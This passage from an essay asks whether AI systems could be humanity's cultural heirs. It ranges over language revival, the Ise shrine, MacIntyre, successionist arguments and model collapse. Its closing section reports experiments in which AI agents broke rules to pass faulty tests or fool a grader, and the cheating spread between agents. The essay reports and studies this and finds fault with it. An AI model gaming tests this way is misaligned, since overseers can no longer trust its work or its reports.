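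Constantine describes two cases that help separate the effect of the records from that of the community. Sakhalin Ainu, once spoken on an island north of Japan, has wax-cylinder recordings from about 1903 and a decade of recordings of Take Asai, its last fluent speaker, who died in 1994. That is far more recorded speech than Baird or Baldwin had. But the linguist Kyoko Murasaki does not think a full revival is realistic, because three generations have not learned the language and no community in Japan would need to use it. She proposes looking after the recordings and holding seminars.

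Aboriginal Tasmanians had word lists from more than 20 colonial recorders, many of whom misheard or misunderstood the speakers. One recorder gave "greeting" and "cough" as translations of the same phrase, which probably meant something like "Hello, I'm sick". No single Tasmanian language was documented well enough to revive, so in the 1990s the community combined what it could recover from all of them into one, *palawa kani*. Three generations of children have now learned it from infancy.

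These two cases suggest that even excellent records do little without a determined community, and that such a community can do a lot with poor ones. Two cases can't prove this, and better records would certainly have helped the Tasmanians, who got a composite language rather than any of the originals. But the cases are some evidence against the backup argument, because readers after human extinction would have no human mother tongue, no living related languages and no ancestors to honour by learning the language. If Zuckermann is right about hybrids, any language they revived would also take on features of their own, which might be nothing like ours.

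### Safeguarding, archives and the Ise shrine

UNESCO's Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage (2003) is a treaty on living practices, including rituals, crafts, performing arts and oral traditions. It defines safeguarding as measures aimed at "ensuring the viability" of that heritage, including documentation, teaching and revitalization. Under this definition, filming a festival would not safeguard it if people stopped holding it. The convention is the closest thing in cultural policy to the IUCN's rule that a species surviving only in captivity has not been conserved, although it applies to governments and not to private archive builders.

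The convention also set up official lists, and critics worry that listing a practice stops it from changing. A government has to describe a festival to get it listed. Tourists and officials may then expect the festival to match the description, and the performers may feel obliged to make it match. The performance scholar Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argued in 2004 that efforts to protect a practice change how people relate to it, because they start to see it as heritage.

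The drafters saw this risk and defined heritage as something communities constantly recreate. Listing also doesn't always affect the people involved very much. In 2019, UNESCO's committee removed the carnival at Aalst, in Belgium, from its list after one float carried antisemitic caricatures, and the carnival went on without the listing. Its makers had been free to change it, and in this case they used that freedom badly. Keeping a practice viable means accepting that people may change it in ways its admirers hate.

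The performance theorist Diana Taylor distinguishes the archive from the repertoire in *The Archive and the Repertoire* (2003). The archive is made up of things that supposedly last, such as documents, buildings and bones. The repertoire is what people do with their bodies and voices, such as dancing, speaking and performing rituals, and people have to be present to pass it on. Taylor says that a video of a performance belongs to the archive and is not itself a performance. She thinks scholars have trusted the archive too much, partly because European conquerors treated writing as the only real form of knowledge, but she doesn't see the two as opposed. Dutcher's songs moved from the archive to the repertoire, then returned to the archive when he recorded his album.

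At the Ise shrine in Japan, skills and rituals have outlasted every object. Carpenters build a new main sanctuary about every 20 years on an empty plot beside the existing one. Priests transfer the deity to the new building at night, and workers then take the old one down. The first rebuilding was in 690 and the sixty-second in 2013, and preparations for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025. Craftspeople also remake more than a thousand treasures and garments. A carpenter who first takes part at 20 can lead the work at 40 and advise at 60, so each generation learns from people who have done it before.

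The new shrine stands next to the old one for a while, which would make it a replica by Rolston's test, but worshippers don't seem to regard it as one. They want to continue the rebuilding and the worship, and fresh timber is part of both. Stonehenge is the opposite case, since its stones have stood for more than 4,000 years but nobody knows what its builders did there.

Ise also had a long interruption. Civil wars stopped the rebuilding of the inner shrine's main sanctuary from 1462 to 1585, so nobody who took part in 1585 had seen it done. Written descriptions dating back to 804 helped them succeed, which is encouraging for the use of archives, but they also had priests who had continued to serve at Ise and carpenters who had kept building elsewhere. The later buildings probably differ from the medieval ones in some details, though people who value the practice of rebuilding more than the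 buildings themselves may not mind.

### MacIntyre on practices and fragments

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes what people get from a practice that they can't get from its products. He defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, which people extend as they try to meet them. He counts farming and chess as practices, but not planting turnips or playing noughts and crosses.

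MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a seven-year-old who wants only candy. The child gets some for playing and more for winning, so he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Candy is an external good, which he could get in other ways. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess requires. These goods are internal to chess, and a child who cheats to win misses them. MacIntyre adds that people can recognize such goods only by taking part, so anyone without that experience is a poor judge of them.

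On this view, an archive can keep a practice's products, its rules and a description of its standards at one moment. It can't keep the internal goods, because nobody is achieving them, or the process by which people revise the standards. MacIntyre calls a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", and nobody continues that argument when it is only stored in an archive.

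His claim about judges seems too strong, since plenty of people who can't play an instrument can recognize good music. But they have usually spent years listening with other people who care about it. A reader who had only scores and reviews would find it much harder to judge.

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* opens with a story in which the public blames scientists for a series of disasters. Mobs burn laboratories and books, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Much later, people try to revive science from torn pages, half-remembered theories and instruments nobody knows how to use. Children memorize parts of the periodic table and recite theorems like spells. Adults argue about relativity using the right words but have lost the background that gave those words their sense. MacIntyre thinks modern moral language is in this state.

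A lunar library would hold whole books, so its readers would be better off than the people in MacIntyre's story. They could also test what they read, since a failed experiment, like a leaking canoe, shows that something is wrong. People reviving a moral tradition would get no such warning, so the story is more convincing about morality, his real subject, than about science.

Chess is a harder test for MacIntyre, because players can write down every move of a game. In Stefan Zweig's novella *Chess Story*, a prisoner in solitary confinement steals a book of 150 master games. He knows little more than the rules, but he learns the games by heart and later beats the world champion. The prisoner is fictional, but Bobby Fischer and his sister did learn the rules from the instructions in a chess set, before he found clubs and teachers.

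A person who learned chess only from books could enjoy the analysis and imagination it involves, and the rules would settle whether a move was legal and who had won. They would have no competition until they found an opponent. Zweig's prisoner, who had only himself to play against, went mad. But if two such readers met and played, it would be odd to deny that they had restarted chess. MacIntyre could accept this, since he says that joining a practice means entering a relationship with its past and present practitioners.

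Some practices, such as chess, can come back from records alone, at least if the readers are human and want to play. Chess is unusually easy to revive because so little of it depends on what other people think. Even with chess, related skills help, as they did with lost crafts. In the tenth century, as-Suli, a master of the older game of shatranj, composed a problem and boasted that nobody could solve it unless he had taught them. The position survived in manuscripts, and Yuri Averbakh published a solution about a thousand years later. Averbakh was a grandmaster of modern chess, which descends from shatranj, so he already had most of the skill he needed.

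## The argument that AI would be humanity's heir

Reviving a language or a game from an archive takes people who want to practise it. The heir argument avoids this difficulty by supposing that the practices never stop, because AI systems take them over before the last humans die. Advocates word the argument differently, but most versions include something like these steps:

1. What matters about humanity is its culture, its minds or its values, and not its biology.
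2. AI systems formed from human culture can have these things too.
3. Children also differ from their parents, sometimes greatly, and are still their heirs.
4. So if AI systems replaced us, this could be an inheritance and not a loss.

The three things in the first premise can come apart. An AI could speak every human language and feel nothing, or feel a great deal and have no interest in anything humans made. Advocates also disagree about which of them the successors would need to have. (How much of human culture AI models actually retain is a separate, factual question.)

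### What the successors would keep

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. Culture still needs people to sustain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec says, culture will pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery". He expects humans to be "usurped by [their] own artificial progeny".

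Moravec describes a gentler handover in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Robot companies pay taxes, and governments give the money to everybody as a pension. Humans stay in charge because only they can vote and because engineers build laws into the robots' motives, so the robots would be more like servants than heirs during this period. Moravec expects few qualms about denying the vote to superior minds, since engineers could make robots that enjoy their role.

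The economist Robin Hanson calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than in DNA for at least ten thousand years. We are now giving AI systems a tendency to value things like laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, and he expects those systems to pass it on when they help build new ones.

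Moravec and Hanson both rely on cultural continuity. If the machines dropped human culture as soon as they could, neither argument would give us a reason to call them heirs.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the AI technique called reinforcement learning, relies less on the idea that AI would be humanity's heir. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us: no government speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. These reasons may show that succession would be hard to prevent, but they don't show that it would be good, and Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be bad.

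Sutton welcomes succession partly because he sees it as a great transition in the history of the universe. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand the minds they make. That doesn't fit today's AI systems very well, since developers train them on huge amounts of data and only partly understand the result. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton also predicts that AI will move from learning from human data to learning from experience. Successors that learn from experience might inherit much less from us than current systems do.

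Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. The cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, was a guest on Faggella's podcast, in the episode *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rudolf Laine, a critic, reports that Faggella considers human love and happiness trivial beside what minds could eventually achieve. Faggella calls what he values "potentia". On a view like this, a successor could forget every human song and still be worthier than one that remembered them.

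Derek Shiller makes a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts with a principle many people accept, that we shouldn't make small gains for ourselves that bring far greater losses to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist. He argues that we have a similar reason to make small sacrifices so that future generations can be much better off. He then assumes that we will be able to make conscious artificial creatures that are free of our cruelty, illness and ageing and need fewer resources than we do. He concludes that we should let our species die out and use the resources for these creatures instead.

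Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could have fewer children than the last. He also says readers may treat the argument as a reductio, meaning that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject one of the assumptions. A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, say that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little.

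Shiller calls the new creatures our "artificial progeny", although his argument doesn't require them to inherit anything from us. For readers who value humanity as part of the world's diversity, he suggests keeping a token number of people in small communities. As the example of 80 people showed, a group that small would lose most human languages and many skills.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating them could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. Artificial offspring could do this alongside human children, so this reason for wanting heirs doesn't involve replacing anybody.

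### Control and experience

Laine (2026) distinguishes two views called successionism. Control successionism is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe in which only AIs experienced anything could be good, and perhaps better than one with humans in it.

Someone can accept either view without the other. If an AI government ruled ten billion contented people, control would have passed to AI, but humans would still be enjoying their lives. If humans died out and AIs kept following a constitution humans had written, only AIs would experience anything, but humans would still have some influence over the future.

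Laine thinks the mild forms of control successionism are reasonable. AI officials might be impossible to bribe, for instance, and could make new kinds of institution possible. He objects to the idea that humans shouldn't make the important judgements, even about their own lives.

A post in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought defends handing control to AIs that pursue what is good. It argues that the future is likely to be far from ideal anyway, so a handover only has to be better than the alternative. It also suggests a deal in which present-day values govern our region of space and AIs produce as much value as possible in distant regions. People could go on living here under that deal, so someone who wants humanity to survive could accept it.

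The heir argument is mostly about experiential succession, because it concerns what would be left without us. If control passed to AIs that experienced nothing, most successionists would presumably call that a loss, however much human culture the AIs had stored.

### The forest parable

Laine tells a story to show what he thinks is wrong with successionist reasoning. You are walking in a forest when a "Forest Successionist" tells you that a much "forestier" forest is possible. You say you like real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The Forest Successionist replies that advanced plastic plants could do all this and more, so your attachment to real ones is backward.

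Laine thinks this makes little sense for forests and even less for love or happiness. Nobody can define these well enough to be sure that an AI maximizing the definition wouldn't lose something important. People who say they value complexity have the same problem, because random noise is the most complex thing by one standard mathematical measure.

One reader replied that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and that Laine should have tried to imagine a better one. The reader imagined a forest with trees the size of redwoods, some bearing peaches and walnuts. Glowing mushrooms light the paths, nothing bites, and the bears never attack. The reader added that loggers have already cut 96% of the old-growth redwood forest on the American West Coast, so many of the forests people now enjoy are replacements. The reader would happily replace many of the poorer forests, but not every forest,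 because variety is valuable.

Neither argument rebuts the other. Laine worries that we will misdescribe what we value and get something that fits only the description. The reader stipulates that their forest is better, which rules this out. But Laine's example of a replacement is plastic, and one bad replacement can't show that every replacement would be bad.

Both also overlook a difference between forests and people. The reader's forest is better largely because people would enjoy walking in it. If AI systems replaced humanity, no human would be left to enjoy the result or to dispute that it was an improvement.

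Laine's remedy is what he calls territoriality, the principle that people may protect themselves and their lineage without first proving that they are the best possible occupants of the universe. The same reader objected that AI companies, or the AIs themselves, could use this principle to claim everything. But a right to stay is more modest than a right to take over. For example, you don't have to prove that you are the best person to live in your house, but this doesn't entitle a stranger to move in.

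### The comparison with children

Difference alone doesn't disqualify an heir. Parents can love a child who rejects their religion and moves to another continent, and most of our great-great-grandparents would disapprove of something about us. Forethought's post similarly says that values will change dramatically over long periods whether or not AI takes control. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. If so, people who choose not to aren't making a mistake, and the comparison to offspring doesn't show that they should welcome replacement.

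Heirs don't have to be biological descendants either. An adopted child can inherit a family's language, recipes and business. But Hanson needs more than this, because he says that evolved instincts to fight our descendants would be a mistake by the standards of natural selection. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, objects that he has missed a basic distinction. The obvious candidate is the distinction between genes and culture. Natural selection gave us instincts to care for children because they carry copies of our DNA, and an AI that inherits our culture carries none. In any case, what natural selection favours is a poor guide to what we should do, since people who use contraception aren't making a moral error.

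It is also unclear whose descendants the AIs would be. Some of Hanson's readers compared the idea to a single family, with its own ethnicity and culture, becoming the ancestors of everyone in the future. The comparison is partly unfair, since developers train AI systems on the writing of millions of people. But a few companies decide how to train them, and people whose languages have little written text contribute much less.

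Children also share a human nature with their parents, which limits how far they can drift. Inherited tendencies seem to have brought the captive zebra finches back towards their normal song, and human children in every culture similarly play, make friends and fall in love. AI systems may have nothing similar to limit their drift. If each generation of AIs kept 99% of the previous generation's values, about 37% would be left after 100 generations, which would take 50 years if developers released two generations a year. The 99% is only an illustration. AIs might be able to copy their values much more accurately than that, but Hanson gives little reason to expect that they would.

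Patel also argued, against Sutton, that being our offspring isn't enough to make somebody a good heir. Nazis were human, he said, and we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat their children, teaching them honesty and a refusal to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

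This attitude seems sensible, though it makes the heir argument depend on how well the education goes. People have always raised children, so parents have some idea of what usually works, but nobody has comparable experience with AI.

Consent is another difference between having children and being replaced by AI. Parents usually choose to have children, and their choice doesn't stop other people from having them. Shiller says a right to reproductive autonomy may protect anyone who wants to go on having children, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. But voluntary replacement would probably never be complete. If 99% of people chose not to have children, more than 80 million others could still continue the species. For humanity to die out, almost everyone would have to agree to have no children, and so would almost all the children of those who didn't agree.

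Parents also normally live alongside their children for decades and then die of old age, not because of anything the children did. If a son poisoned his father and took over the family business, few people would call it just an inheritance, even if he ran the business very well.

The heir argument is difficult to use as a defense of replacing humans with AI. Caring for one's parents is among the human values we would most like AIs to inherit. AIs that had inherited it would presumably want to keep us alive, so getting rid of us would be evidence that they hadn't. An advocate could answer that humans often neglect their elders and have killed one another throughout history, so ruthless AIs might be true heirs to some of our culture, but that is hardly a reason to welcome them. The argument is more persuasive if humans die out for some other reason, such as a pandemic, and the AIs carry on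 without us.

### Descendants and competitors

A species can disappear by gradually evolving into another, which biologists sometimes call pseudoextinction because the lineage continues. It can also disappear because a competitor replaces it, as grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels in most of England. The greys live in the same woods and eat many of the same foods, but nobody thinks of them as the red squirrels' heirs.

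Nina Panickssery uses a similar contrast in *Why I am not a successionist*. She has no objection to chimps evolving into us (strictly, chimps and humans share an ancestor, but this doesn't affect her point). She imagines chimps raising llamas for meat, until the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks this would be a quite different kind of process, even if the llamas were better than the chimps in every way.

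Panickssery prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, without claiming that only biological humans have value. She wouldn't let anyone sterilize her relatives to make room for smarter and kinder people. Shiller would reply that attachments of this kind also lead to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But refusing to be replaced by beings that don't exist yet looks more like favouring your family than mistreating someone else's.

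Her view also allows a lot of change. If a computer simulated her family and all their descendants at enormous speed, and everyone in the simulation really lived a full life, she thinks that might be fine. She might even agree to become her own distant descendant, one genetic edit at a time, if she could reflect on and endorse each step. She wants an unbroken series of people, each of whom matters and none of whom is pushed aside by someone else.

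AI systems don't fit either biological case very well. Unlike grey squirrels, they are made by the species they might replace and learn from its records, but they don't descend from us as birds descend from dinosaurs. They are perhaps closest to llamas that replace chimps after the chimps have taught them to live like chimps. The teaching would make the takeover less of a loss, but it wouldn't make the llamas the chimps' descendants.

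Sutton wondered in the same interview whether we might be like the Neanderthals "that give rise to Homo sapiens". The example doesn't help his case, because modern humans evolved in Africa and largely displaced the Neanderthals, though the two groups interbred. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA, but few people would say that the Neanderthals have survived in us.

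Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton discussed these questions with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and the bucardo seem to be counterexamples. People didn't set out to exterminate either species, but a smarter species can wipe out another through hunger or carelessness.

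### Why the view spreads

Jan Kulveit (2025) tries to explain why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He thinks ideas often spread because they relieve tension between people's other beliefs. Many people who build AI have heard that it might kill everyone, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or trust that new technology generally makes life better. Believing that AI is our rightful heir makes all this easier to live with, because the builders become heroes and the loss becomes a kind of progress.

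Kulveit adds that AI systems can spread such ideas themselves. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may win people's sympathy and time, and some talk about a grand partnership between humans and AI. Companies, by contrast, train their systems to seem harmless and content.

This is plausible as a partial explanation, although Kulveit offers reasoning and not measurements. It doesn't show that successionism is false, because people can have a motive to believe something that is true. If such explanations refuted beliefs, they would also refute the fear of AI catastrophe, which one of Kulveit's readers pointed out could be explained in the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that this fear appeals to people who like to feel they possess a secret. Another reader wondered whether near-certainty of doom might be comforting, because it means that your own failures make little difference.

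If AI developers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it is weak evidence for it. But we can examine Shiller's principle and Hanson's definition of a gene ourselves, so we don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of them.

Kulveit told one reader that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. Shiller comes close to doing so, but he leaves open whether we should accept his conclusion or reject his assumptions.

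Kulveit also objects to the arguments themselves. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get would be good. This is a serious problem for the heir argument, because its premises might be true of AIs that wise people had developed patiently over centuries but false of the ones that competing companies will build in the next few years.

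### Who counts as a successionist

In October 2026, Torres objected that the term "AI successionism" draws attention away from the people who hope to merge with machines or upload their minds. Some of them strongly oppose AI successionism, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island.

Torres gives Sam Altman of OpenAI as an example, since he has said that we can survive only by merging with machines and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitize his brain. Torres also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he says they carry risks. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.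 They could upload their minds instead. (This is a guest's paraphrase, so the host's exact words may have been different.)

Torres is right that these views differ, and the difference matters for the heir argument. A person who gradually became digital might keep their memories and relationships, so they would have a better claim to continue humanity than a machine that had only read about us. Moravec wrote in 1994 that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself, depending on how you look at it. But whether the people involved change or die makes a large difference to them.

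Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", which seems too broad. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The argument for including people like him is that enhanced beings would find ordinary humans useless and in the way, so they wouldn't keep us for long. That may be true, but it is a prediction, not a description of what Amodei wants. It also assumes that the new beings would keep only what was useful to them, though humans look after elderly parents and California condors without expecting much in return.

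Nobody seems to know how many successionists there are. Laine thinks they are still few but increasingly influential among the people who shape AI. Panickssery believes a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI, though one of her readers flatly disagreed. A former congressman at a symposium on worthy successors wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". These are impressions, not survey results, but Faggella had good reason to exaggerate support for his view, so his remark is decent evidence that the view is rare among the public.

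The number of successionists also depends on the definition. Many people might let AI systems take over some of the work of government, which is a mild form of what Laine calls control successionism. Far fewer would be happy for AIs to be the only beings left. But this smaller group wouldn't need to persuade the public to have an effect, because a few companies make most of the decisions about how to build the most advanced AI.

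## Whether AI systems carry on human culture

The heir argument depends on AI systems that would carry on human culture after people were gone. They would have to take part in the culture by learning it, passing it on and changing it. An archive couldn't do this because it only stores what people made, and a tool would be useless with nobody left to use it.

### Archive, tool or participant

A model file on a disk is a record, like a book. Unlike a book, it can answer a question or write a new song in an old style once someone runs it.

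*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes models as tools that let people use information other people have accumulated, much as writing, print and libraries do. A large model also works somewhat like a market. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody can work out from the price what each of them knew. Similarly, a model condenses a huge body of text and loses much of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

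Their reason for not calling models agents is that people explore the world, revise their beliefs and think of new goals, and cultural technologies are useful only because people do these things. There would be little point in copying old ideas if nobody had new ones. By this reasoning, models would be of little use without humans.

Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day have these abilities, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it. That judgement has aged, as Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction as a common part of modern work. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the 2025 article, still says it is a mistake to see large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. It may be right about motives,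 but an AI agent can write a new book, unlike a printing press, so comparing AI with older technologies tells us little about what agents would do if left alone.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that intelligent machines are changing all three processes by which cultures evolve: variation, transmission and selection. AI systems find new strategies for games, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommender systems affect whom people learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people select among AI systems, so human preferences shape how the machines behave.

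*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. The machines found strategies that people rarely discover but can easily learn, and the human players kept using them after the machines were gone. So machines can add something lasting to a culture, but the experiment doesn't show that they could keep up a tradition by themselves, because people kept these strategies going.

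### What training takes in

AI systems can carry on only the parts of human culture that reach them, and language models learn mostly from text on the web. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, but only 18.5% of people speak it. Chinese accounts for 5.6% of the pages and is spoken by 14.3% of people, while Arabic accounts for 0.7% and is spoken by 4.1%. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models, reports that Tagalog's share is only 0.010% because people in the Philippines mostly use English online.

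Many developers train their models on data with an even larger share of English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had several openly available models generate 100,000 random passages each and counted how many were in each language. English made up a much larger share of these passages than of Common Crawl, which suggests that the same was true of the models' training data.

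Training on text in a particular language matters less for mathematics than for knowledge of the culture. Takase and Honda compared a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) with a Japanese model about a tenth of the size. The large model solved 82% of a set of school maths problems in Japanese, and the small one 60%. But on a quiz about Japan, the small model scored 68% and the large one 48%. Across the models they tested, knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the amount of computing spent on Japanese text, not with the total amount. They tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, and the largest models today probably know far more about Japan. Still, the result suggests that a model doesn't learn a particular culture just by becoming more capable.

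Most languages are much worse off than Japanese. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on whether they appear in training collections, models and tests, and whether they have grammars, dictionaries and translated texts. Nearly three-quarters scored below 10, and only 2.4% scored above 50. The averages they report imply that about 3,600 languages scored zero, which means they found nothing for those languages, not even a dictionary.

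The broadest model in the index lists 1,849 languages, but the broadest test covers 204, so nobody can easily check whether the model can use most of the languages it lists. The index leaves out models whose developers don't disclose which languages they support, so it may understate what the leading commercial systems can do.

Training also misses most of what people do but don't write about. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, in The American Scholar, quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern: "if it wasn't written down, it isn't written down." So Gwern and the economist Tyler Cowen encourage people to write for AI readers. They hope to influence what future systems value, and perhaps to leave enough of themselves for an AI to recreate them.

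*Writing For The AIs*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that writing for AIs would probably have little effect. If an AI averages everything it reads, one essay would barely change the result, and if it thinks for itself, a very intelligent AI would soon have little to gain from the essay. Companies also train their models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, whatever the text suggests. This argument seems right for most individual essays but is less convincing for a small language, where one person's recordings could be a large part of what an AI learns about it.

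### Model collapse

Even a culture that models have learned well might not last if later models learned only from earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied this problem and called it model collapse. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Developers train a model on human text, in which some things are common and others rare.
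2. The model generates a limited amount of new text. By chance, some of the rare things don't appear in it.
3. Developers train the next model only on that text. The new model has never seen the missing things, so it doesn't produce them.
4. Each further round loses more, until in the extreme case only one thing is left.

Suppose a proverb makes up, on average, one in every 1,000 sayings that a model generates, and the next model is trained on 1,000 of those sayings. There is a 37% chance that the proverb won't be among them. If it is missing, the next model can't recover it, even if it copies its training data perfectly.

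Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original. Chance can cause collapse, but so can a model too simple to represent what it learns from, or a training method that introduces errors. In their main experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text the previous one had generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth version produced text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

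Later research made collapse look easier to avoid. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse if developers kept the human text and added generated text to it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They also found eight definitions of collapse in the research, which helps explain why people disagree about whether it happens. They don't expect a catastrophic decline in realistic conditions, but they expect models to lose some rare cases and say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

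*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided that everything it learns from traces back to stable sources. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show that filtering generated data for quality can make collapse worse. If the filter compares new text with an incomplete sample of real text, it throws out the rare cases that the sample lacks. For example, an AI that judged all poetry by English poetry could throw out most of the world's verse.

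### Is it like inbreeding?

Journalists have compared model collapse to inbreeding, and the mathematics is similar. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that in a simplified version of the process, the diversity of an AI's knowledge falls by the same formula as heterozygosity in a zoo population. The number of generated samples that each new model learns from replaces twice the effective population size (2N_e) in the formula.

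Fresh human data acts like immigration from another population. Gilestro found that diversity depends on the number of human samples added per generation, not their share of the total. When m human samples are mixed with a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the level in the human data. One human sample per generation keeps two-thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%.

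Rare items are harder to keep. If an item makes up one in 10,000 of the human data, ten samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it, and even 10,000 samples have only a 63% chance. Using human data about the topic we want to keep helps. In Gilestro's simulation, human data about a single topic kept roughly half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics kept 7%. To keep Myaamia, then, AI systems would need to go on learning from Myaamia texts, because general human writing would help much less.

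Collapse differs from inbreeding in several ways. Inbred animals often die young because they inherit the same harmful gene from both parents, whereas collapse is only a loss of variety. Developers can also keep old models and old data and go back to them, while a zoo can't usually breed from dead ancestors. Gilestro combined language models over six generations and found that combining one with its own ancestor from three generations earlier worked much better than combining it with an unrelated contemporary, though leaving the models uncombined worked better still. A zoo would not expect breeding antelope with their great-grandparents to work better than breeding them with unrelated antelope.

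Models can also pass on what they have learned, which animals can't do through their genes, and they don't copy exactly. Some networks in Gilestro's tests spread their guesses to things they had never seen, which slowed the collapse but added errors, while others favoured common things and collapsed faster. A test that rejects wrong answers can also help, at least in subjects that have right answers, such as mathematics, but it is hard to think of a similar test for a lullaby.

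Human extinction would end new human writing, but existing writing could survive. If AI systems kept a good archive and trained every new generation partly on it, they could avoid most of the collapse caused by training on their own output. An archive used this way would be much more useful than one on the Moon with nobody to read it. But like seeds in a seed bank, the human part of the culture would never change again, and any new songs or arguments would have to come from the AI systems.

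### What AI agents pass to one another

Some evidence now suggests that AI systems pass behaviour to one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

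Agents that saw only honest work in their team's shared record cheated 4% of the time. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The agents may have copied the cheat simply because it worked, since no correct solution could pass the faulty test. But copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. So the agents seem to have responded partly to what the group approved of, which is more like following a norm than learning a technique.

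The agents also responded to criticism. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did if an honest agent had posted a warning, and only two did after a second warning. In a similar case, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, writes that a way to fool the grader spread in 27 minutes, and that about a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

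The norm was quite fragile, though. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that hadn't). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure fell to 39%. A tradition has to survive the replacement of its members, but most of this effect was lost when the agent was replaced. On a different programming problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

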